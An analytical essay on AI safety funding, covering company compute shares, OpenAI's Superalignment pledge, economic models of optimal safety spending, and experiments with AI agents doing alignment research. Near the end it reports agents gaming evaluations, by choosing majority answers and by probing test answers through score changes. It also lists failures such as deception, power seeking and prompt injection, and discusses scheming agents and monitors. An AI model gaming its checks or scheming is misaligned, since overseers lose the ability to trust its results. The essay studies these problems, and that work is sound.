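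Two other sets of percentages could be mistaken for data. The 5 percent safety share in Gan's model is an assumption, though he cites Anthropic's figure beside it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates what a disclosure might look like, using an invented company that devotes 66 percent of its compute to capability research.

Dean and Larsen's proposal would replace some of the guessing. Each company would log every workload with the chip-hours it used, who ran it, and the model and data involved, then classify the workloads and publish the totals. They argue that basic logging would not be reliable if a company were determined to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to check capability research, which uses most of the compute in their example. It would be much less useful for safety research,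 because if the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023, as Gan notes, it said it would use 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. A new Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was to do the work.

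The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because "secured to date" fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be 2.5 percent of its compute three years later. If it doubled every six months, as Anthropic's compute spending recently did, the share would be 0.3 percent. The wording also doesn't specify whether the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout the four years or an amount of computing equal to a fifth of the stock, spread over the period, which would be much less.

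Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Kahn relied on unnamed sources, and other teams at OpenAI also did safety research that the company might count towards the pledge. But his sources and Leike agree that the team had trouble getting the compute OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI published no account of who used which chips, so outsiders could learn this only when people left and talked.

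### Promises, staff and grades

More recent commitments don't include numbers like that. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams would make sure controls work, independent auditors would assess them, and a committee of each company's board would oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. A company could meet all its terms without starting a new research project, though it would probably have to hire more people to run and check its controls.

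In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, equal to almost 3 percent of its September headcount, to security, reliability and privacy. Part of this is clearly work on safeguards, because better security can keep thieves from stealing a model's weights. But customers also pay for reliability and privacy, and the company might well have improved them even if it had no concern about dangerous AI. None of the three is alignment research, so counting all 150 engineers as "safety staff" would sharply raise the total without anyone new studying whether models pursue the right goals.

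The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, in the December 2025 edition. The index is a better guide to how companies behave than to how much they spend. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, and an inexpensive policy such as protecting whistleblowers can raise them. A company could also spend heavily on research that fails and get little credit for it. The institute's campaigning may make its standards stricter than a neutral body's, but that would affect the level of the grades more than the companies' ranking.

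### What companies give to outsiders

Company gifts to outside researchers are easier to count because the donors usually announce them. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the British-run Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the fund. That would pay for about twelve grants at the fund's average of about £450,000. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money doesn't influence which projects the fund selects and only lets it support more of those that reviewers have already approved.

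OpenAI justifies the gift with an argument similar to the one Resolution's founders make for staying outside the companies. It devotes much of its alignment work to methods that can keep pace with its models, and thinks outsiders are better placed to try theoretical and exploratory ideas that fit no company's plans. The fund supports work in fields as distant from model training as economic theory and cryptography. OpenAI adds that such research would matter most if today's dominant methods stop working on stronger systems. $7.5 million is a small sum to spend preparing for that possibility if the company takes it seriously.

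The AI Safety Fund is older and about as small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, part of it from philanthropic partners including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. One round of grants gave more than $5 million to 11 projects out of over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, is using its grant to build monitors that detect AI agents secretly working against their users. Another grantee, the California Institute of Technology, is working on detecting dangerous proteins, a defensive technology. The fund's original manager announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum now runs the fund and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed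 at urgent problems.

Google DeepMind's joint fund with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others for work on interacting AI agents is worth $10 million. Even if companies had provided all the money in both shared funds, those funds and OpenAI's gift would total less than $30 million. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every 15 hours in the first half of 2026. The funding total leaves out what Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon gave to the Alignment Project, since nobody has published those amounts, and free access to models, which may be worth more to some researchers than a grant.

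A much larger gift could come from Anthropic's shares. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that 5 percent of them will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, which would make that stake worth about $48 billion. It would be worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that some reports expect after the listing. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the contribution among the costly things the company has done for the public good. The fund's name does not commit it to AI safety, but if it gave even 1 percent of a $48 billion stake to outside safety research, that would be about $480 million, far more than the companies' announced gifts so far.

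## The case for spending far more

The thirteen funders' plans for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts the right amount at 1 percent of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year and more than a hundred times what the funders plan. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a column first published by the New York Times in 2025, compared a similar figure with an estimate that the world had spent a little over $100 million in the previous year. That was 0.03 percent of what Jones could justify, and the 2026 plans would raise the share to about 0.6 percent.

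### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Jones starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million, when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next ten to twenty years, people could reasonably pay 5–10 percent of their income each year to remove it.

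The response to Covid-19 is a precedent for a sacrifice on this scale. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a virus with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

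The calculation still needs to include how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, a typical person has income $y$, spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability $\delta(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(c) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V,$$

where $u(c)$ is the wellbeing that comes from consumption now, $V$ is the value of the rest of the person's life, and $\beta$ discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

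$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V.$$

The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, times the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by $x$ and dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ leaves $x/c$ on the left. If $s$ is the share of income spent on reducing risk, $x/c$ equals $s/(1-s)$. Multiplying and dividing the right side by $\delta(x)$ then gives Jones's condition:

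$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{-\delta'(x)\,x}{\delta(x)}\right) \times \delta(x) \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

The term in large brackets is the elasticity of risk to spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The formula multiplies this elasticity by the risk and by the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones then puts in numbers that he considers cautious. He supposes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of its level, so the elasticity is 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1 percent. Annual consumption per person is about $56,000, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it. The product is

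$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%,$$

and since $s$ is small, $s/(1-s)$ is almost the same as $s$. In slides from July 2025, Jones gets the same 1.8 percent from an elasticity ten times as large and a risk ten times as small. The condition depends only on the product, so a person who thinks the danger is slight but easy to reduce can agree on the budget with someone who thinks it is serious and stubborn.

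The elasticity of safety research changes with the amount already spent. When spending is close to zero, so is the elasticity, because a 1 percent increase buys very little. Jones needs the elasticity at the best level of spending, which no country has come near, so his full model replaces the single guess with a curve.

### The calibrated model

The curve divides the risk into a part that money can remove and a part that it can't:

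$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\varphi$ is the removable share, $N$ is the number of people who each spend $x$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the removable part shrinks. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and the danger arrives after ten years. To set $\alpha$, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, a fraction he calls $\xi$. The first year's worth of GDP would then cut the removable risk from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent, and a second would cut it to 0.125 percent.

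The table gives some of Jones's results. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the baseline.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
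| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

More effective safety research can raise or lower the best budget. The best share of GDP to spend is 15.8 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The share falls to 12.5 percent if the same spending would remove four-fifths, because society needs less money to remove most of that risk, and to 7.2 percent if it would remove only a fifth, because the money achieves so little.

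Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from zero to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. The average depends heavily on the ranges he chose. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, it rose to 20.7 percent.

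In a third of the original runs, the best amount was zero. This happens when even the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Jones gives an approximate test for it:

$$\xi \times T \times \text{WTP} < 1,$$

where $T$ is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP per head. A 40-year-old will have used up a quarter of their remaining life by the time the danger arrives, so in the baseline Jones counts the life as worth about 120 years of consumption instead of 180. Half of a 1 percent risk to such a life is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The left side is then $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$, comfortably above one.

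If spending is five times less effective, or the removable share is five times smaller, the 3 becomes 0.6 and the best budget is zero. The drop is abrupt. Jones's equation still gives 7.2 percent of GDP when spending a year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk, but solving it for lower values gives zero once that figure falls to about 15 percent, and nobody can tell those two cases apart in advance.

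### A problem with the units

In dollar terms, the baseline spending would cost more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. By Jones's own reasoning, even removing the whole 1 percent risk is worth only $100,000.

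The mismatch seems to come from the units. The model measures spending in ten-year periods, so a year's GDP counts as a tenth of a unit, but it leaves the value of life at 180 single years of consumption, which would be 18 in ten-year periods. With consistent units, the 3 in Jones's test becomes 0.3, and the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero.

This correction weakens the case for spending more but does not eliminate it. The cautious example falls from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent a year, but for the United States that is still about $56 billion, or thirty times what the thirteen funders plan to give. If the initial risk is raised to 5 percent and everything else stays at the baseline, recommended spending in the corrected full model is about 8 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10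 percent, depending on the question. His model uses the risk over roughly a decade, though, and some of those researchers may have had a longer period in mind.

The correction undermines one of the argument's main attractions. Gilson quotes Jones as saying that even a 1 percent probability would justify "economically large and meaningful" action. But at the baseline level of effectiveness, a person who cares only about people alive today would need to put the risk above about 2.4 percent before spending anything. If research is five times less effective than Jones assumes, even a 10 percent risk wouldn't justify any spending.

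### Whether money buys safety

The effectiveness of safety spending matters this much, but Jones assumed it without measuring it. In his July 2025 slides, he lists the evidence on effectiveness among the open questions. Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

Gan's own model has the same gap. He fits the productivity of safety research to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and estimates how long a developer would need to bring the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit. If all the developer's compute went to safety, the research would take at least 17 months, within the 30 months that development may last in his scenario. If the fitted productivity were five times too high, the research would take about 86 months.

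Willingness to pay for a result does not show that anyone can provide it. A patient with an incurable disease might give everything they own for a cure that no hospital has. Jones allows for this with the removable share $\varphi$, which explains many of the runs in which the best budget is zero. But his curve also assumes that the removable part shrinks smoothly as spending grows, with no shortage of capable researchers and no wait for experiments to finish. Checking that assumption would require evidence on how quickly money turns into working safeguards.

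Some safety spending may increase the risk from AI. In a comment on a forum post about Jones's paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten), one reader asks how much risk reduction the model assumes per dollar. The reader notes that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Safety work could increase the risk if, for example, it also made AI much more capable. In Jones's model, however, more spending always lowers the risk.

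Another objection, from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Anyone who doubts this can use a lower value for $\delta_0$, and cutting it tenfold, to 0.1 percent, makes the best budget zero even in Jones's original version.

Jones replies to such doubts that the exact number is unknowable but the direction is clear. Life is so valuable, he argues, that a risk which is merely "there and not zero" deserves action. This goes further than his model, in which some risks above zero still lead to no spending. His stronger defence is that the simulations already include pessimistic assumptions, and most runs still favour spending at least 1 percent of GDP. But the problem with the units affects every run, so it weakens that defence too.

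Other economists have mostly accepted the conclusion but noted gaps. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, says the main point seems "incontrovertible", but adds that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. Jones has suggested that a tax on AI chips could raise the money. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" and argues that economists shouldn't abandon important problems because they lack data.

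Lashkari's point supports doing the analysis more than it supports any particular budget. But a society that doesn't know whether safety research is effective could still spend something between nothing and 15.8 percent of GDP. Raising the thirteen funders' total tenfold would cost about 0.06 percent of American GDP. If that money produced safeguards, the result would be the first real evidence on whether much larger sums were worthwhile. If it produced little, the loss would be small by Jones's standards. The case for a first large increase is therefore stronger than the case for any of his percentages.

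### Paying to remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach even larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)* by asking a different question. They imagine a benevolent planner in a world where AI systems have taken over the main decisions and the economy is growing very fast. The AI may turn out to be misaligned, in which case everyone dies at once, or it may be aligned at first but resist correction when circumstances change, in which case everyone dies later. The planner can eliminate both risks by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever.

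The most cited version of the result assumes that each failure has only a 1 percent chance of happening and that the delayed one comes after 50 years. The planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year. The exact share depends on how fast the economy grows and on the discount rate, which is how much less the planner values future wellbeing for each year of delay.

| Discount rate | Share of consumption paid, 5% growth | Share paid, 30% growth |
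|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% | 96% |
| 1% | 23% | 52% |
| 3% | 15% | 25% |
| 5% | 12% | 18% |

The planner in this table gains the same amount of wellbeing from each doubling of consumption (logarithmic utility). Growiec and Prettner consider this conservative, because most evidence suggests that people are more averse to risk. A more risk-averse planner would either pay almost everything or refuse to develop the technology. At a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, a planner with the risk aversion they consider realistic would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent in exchange for the boom.

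They conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". The spending estimate they cite, $50 million in 2020, is out of date, but updating it wouldn't close a gap of this size. The larger problem is that their model doesn't include research. It assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, so the result is an upper limit on what society should pay for perfect safety. It doesn't show what the first or the hundredth billion dollars of research would achieve.

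The risks are also larger than they look. Growiec and Prettner associate the two 1 percent figures with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. In the scenario they match to his view, such powerful AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, then a 1 percent chance of taking over, and then about a 2 percent chance of causing doom, which makes the overall chance of doom about 0.01 percent. The planner pays after the takeover, when the risk is already about 2 percent. A planner deciding beforehand would face only a 0.5 percent chance of a takeover, which, at 3 percent discounting and 30 percent growth, would reduce the payment from 25 percent of consumption to about 0.14 percent. For the United States, this is still more than $25 billion a year.

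A less visible assumption sets the value of being alive. When wellbeing is logarithmic in consumption, that value depends on the ratio of people's consumption to the minimum they need to survive. The paper's figures imply a ratio of about 47,000. If it were 47, the lowest payment in the table would fall from 12 percent to about 5 percent.

### People who do not exist yet

Most of these calculations count only people alive today, or treat future people as one continuing population. Longtermists, who think protecting the long-run future should be a central moral priority, would also count the enormous number of people who could live later if humanity survives. In a chapter on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument implies governments should cut the risk of extinction even at extreme cost to the present generation, and that democratic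 governments can't base policy on that. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending.

Jones takes the same position, but in his model even slight concern for the future greatly raises the best level of spending. When he adds a single future generation as large as today's population to the baseline, and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, the best share of GDP to spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. With the units corrected, it rises from zero to about 5 percent. So at a risk of 1 percent and Jones's baseline effectiveness, the case for spending depends on caring about at least some people who haven't been born. At a risk of several percent, spending is justified without that concern, so Shulman and Thornley's position holds.

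The discount rate affects Jones's result less than Growiec and Prettner's. Jones considers a danger that arrives within about a decade, and he discounts by only 1 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner count benefits that continue forever in a growing economy, so the choice between a 1 percent and a 3 percent rate can halve their result in the table above. No experiment can settle which rate is right, because the rate partly reflects how much people today think they owe to people in the future.

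People's impatience is a poor guide to how much to spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The paradox of doom*, find that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less sure of having a future to save for. The greater the threat, the less they see themselves gaining from paying to avert it. This may help explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. A government that used its citizens' discount rate would therefore cut its safety budget as the danger grew.

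### A third of research budgets

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, Gan reports. It also estimated that only 1–3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

A fixed fraction has practical advantages over a share of GDP. Nobody has to agree on the risk or the value of a life before applying it, and safety research grows automatically when capability research does. But the fraction isn't tied to what the money achieves, and companies could meet it partly by relabelling existing work, especially since ethical use is a broad category.

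For Anthropic, a third would be more than five times its 6 percent estimate, or about $2 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. If the extra compute came from capability research, the developer in Gan's model would have to cut capability's share of its compute from 50 to about 37 percent, which would slow progress by about 14 percent.

The one-third rule calls for far less spending than Jones's minimum of $310 billion. At Anthropic's spending in early 2026, the rule would yield about $4 billion of safety compute a year, so nearly eighty companies spending as much as Anthropic would have to follow it to reach that minimum.

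## The case for having AI systems do the safety research

A shortage of researchers would soon limit spending on Jones's scale. About 600 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, according to estimates in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Even Jones's minimum of $310 billion a year would be more than $500 million per researcher. Many people at frontier developers think the solution is automated safety research, in which AI systems do much or most of the work.

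In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people, Transformer reports. But he considers it "much easier" to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it well. That model could then work on aligning the smarter systems. The companies fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust", as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts it. The plan also suits the companies commercially, because the stronger models they already want to build would be part of the solution.

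### From running experiments to aligning successors

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the plan before criticising it. People first confirm that an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The agent then does the practical work of alignment research. It writes code, runs experiments and tries to provoke other models into misbehaving, while people choose the questions and interpret the results.

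As agents improve, they start to propose their own methods, and later new ways of measuring alignment. People read the results and decide which projects continue, much as a funding agency does. Eventually each generation of agents helps align the next one and gathers the evidence that it is safe. Proponents hope each generation will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the older agents can still align it.

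An unnoticed mistake at one handover could spoil all the later ones. If each handover had an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, a chain of ten would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. So the plan needs human checks that keep working as the research gets harder to follow.

Some parts of safety work are much easier to automate than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what developers should aim for and how to measure it) and direct alignment work (making a particular system more aligned). He thinks empirical research is the most obvious fit for the abilities AI systems are gaining now.

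### Buying research by the hour

If agents can do the research, a funder can buy more of it by paying for compute instead of waiting for people to train as researchers. An experiment at Anthropic gives an idea of the price. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect answers. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

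Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing code and findings, then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that price, $10 million would buy about 450,000 hours, which is what 200 people work in a year. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, especially on problems without a score.

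Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, which "means lots of tokens", according to its launch post. Tokens are the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models. Resolution also wants GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs.

Money alone may not buy the best agents, however. Anthropic deliberately limited what its Claude Fable 5 model can do in frontier AI research, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) could not test the company's strongest model in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Such limits may slow capability research elsewhere, but they can also leave outside safety researchers with weaker agents than the developer's own staff have. A funder can help by paying for the security that developers may demand before they share a model. One of Resolution's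 reasons for being large is that it can spread this cost over many projects.

The results of the Anthropic experiment also depended heavily on the test. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. Their second-best method made the coding result worse, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's own production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

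The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others worked out the correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. People will have to do much of that design work, so funding only compute wouldn't address the bottleneck.

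### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The best evidence for the plan comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, openly available models. A later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which is more cautious and fits the results better. Earlier that year, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had built an agent that reduced a few such failures with little human help. The August experiment covered more failures and compared the agents with humans.

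| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that a user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
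| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of a goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five other agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and submitted its code. A monitoring model rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents could read one another's results before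 trying again.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 percent of its gap. The researchers then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values before taking a root. A method that produced no improvement on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, regardless of its other results. They also disqualified methods that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

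According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the agents' success depended on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

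For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored methods. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to overstate how good that method is. And the strongest alignment researchers may not have taken part, since most of them are busy with other work.

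The headline figures for deception make the agents' lead over the human researchers look larger than it was. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic writes that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly 65 to 70 percent of the gap.

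The costs may interest a funder more than the ranking does. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so an eight-hour attempt cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the GPUs. Anthropic got some 150 tested ideas for about the price of one untested human idea. A researcher who could look through those results and improve the best of them might do better than either the researcher or the agents alone. Chen and colleagues suggest this division of labour.

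Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. But they had all read the survey of human research and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can make good use of existing ideas than that they no longer need people to come up with new ones.

A smaller trial came closer to the last stage of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the audit score that Chen and colleagues reported at the end. They did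 not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

### Proofs as a second filter

Resolution proposes that agents do theory as well as experiments. Agents can produce a lot of research that looks like progress but isn't. Requiring a theory to explain existing experiments and also predict new ones gives two chances to catch a false result. Resolution also writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and argues that theory can show which experiments are worth running.

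Debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, shows how the two filters could work together. A theorist might prove that honest arguments win if both systems play as well as possible. But the proof would be of little use if real training never produced systems that play that well, and experiments could reveal whether it does. Experiments alone might show that debate works on today's models without giving any reason to expect it to work on stronger ones.

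Resolution thinks that having AI systems do safety research has only recently become practical. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, and frontier models have begun to do original mathematics. A computer can reliably check every step of a formal proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and accepts that today's models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. It therefore plans to hire experienced people, have them work closely with the agents, and use their choices as data to improve the models' judgement.

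The theorems will also describe simplified versions of real training, so a proof can never provide complete confidence. The two filters help less if they share a mistake, which could happen if the same model chooses the theorem and interprets the experiment. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other's work, which should help unless they learned the same mistake from similar data. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the agents is scheming. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, also co-wrote the main critique of the plan.

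### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In that critique, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as good. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is consistently wrong. People can't correct an agent's answers if they make the same mistakes, and training the agent to win their approval would teach it those mistakes.

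One such task is deciding how much a test on a weak, safe model reveals about a stronger one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten studies would each miss a scheming system 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss the system, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5 percent. The overall conclusion could be badly overconfident even if the uncertainty reported in each study were correct.

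Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to review. They may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Later, agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow.

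Science usually corrects its errors through repeated attempts, but a mistaken safety assessment may not allow a second attempt, because it could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. This is a strong objection to letting AI agents decide whether their successors are safe, but a weaker one to having them search for safety methods, because people can test a method before relying on it. Wen and colleagues say that, for now, they need far less time to understand and check the agents' ideas than to come up with them.

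Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. But checking whether the skill has carried over again requires judging the difficult task. With the second remedy, someone still has to combine the parts, and the problem of shared mistakes arose at that step.

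### The same model without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 open research questions, whereas Chen and colleagues had given it a score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, which came partly from researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model's data has changed in a way the model can't handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

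They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but made poor decisions about what to study. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but chose one after five hours. When small experiments failed, the agents gave up their ambitious ideas and made narrower claims. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money for tokens would not have helped.

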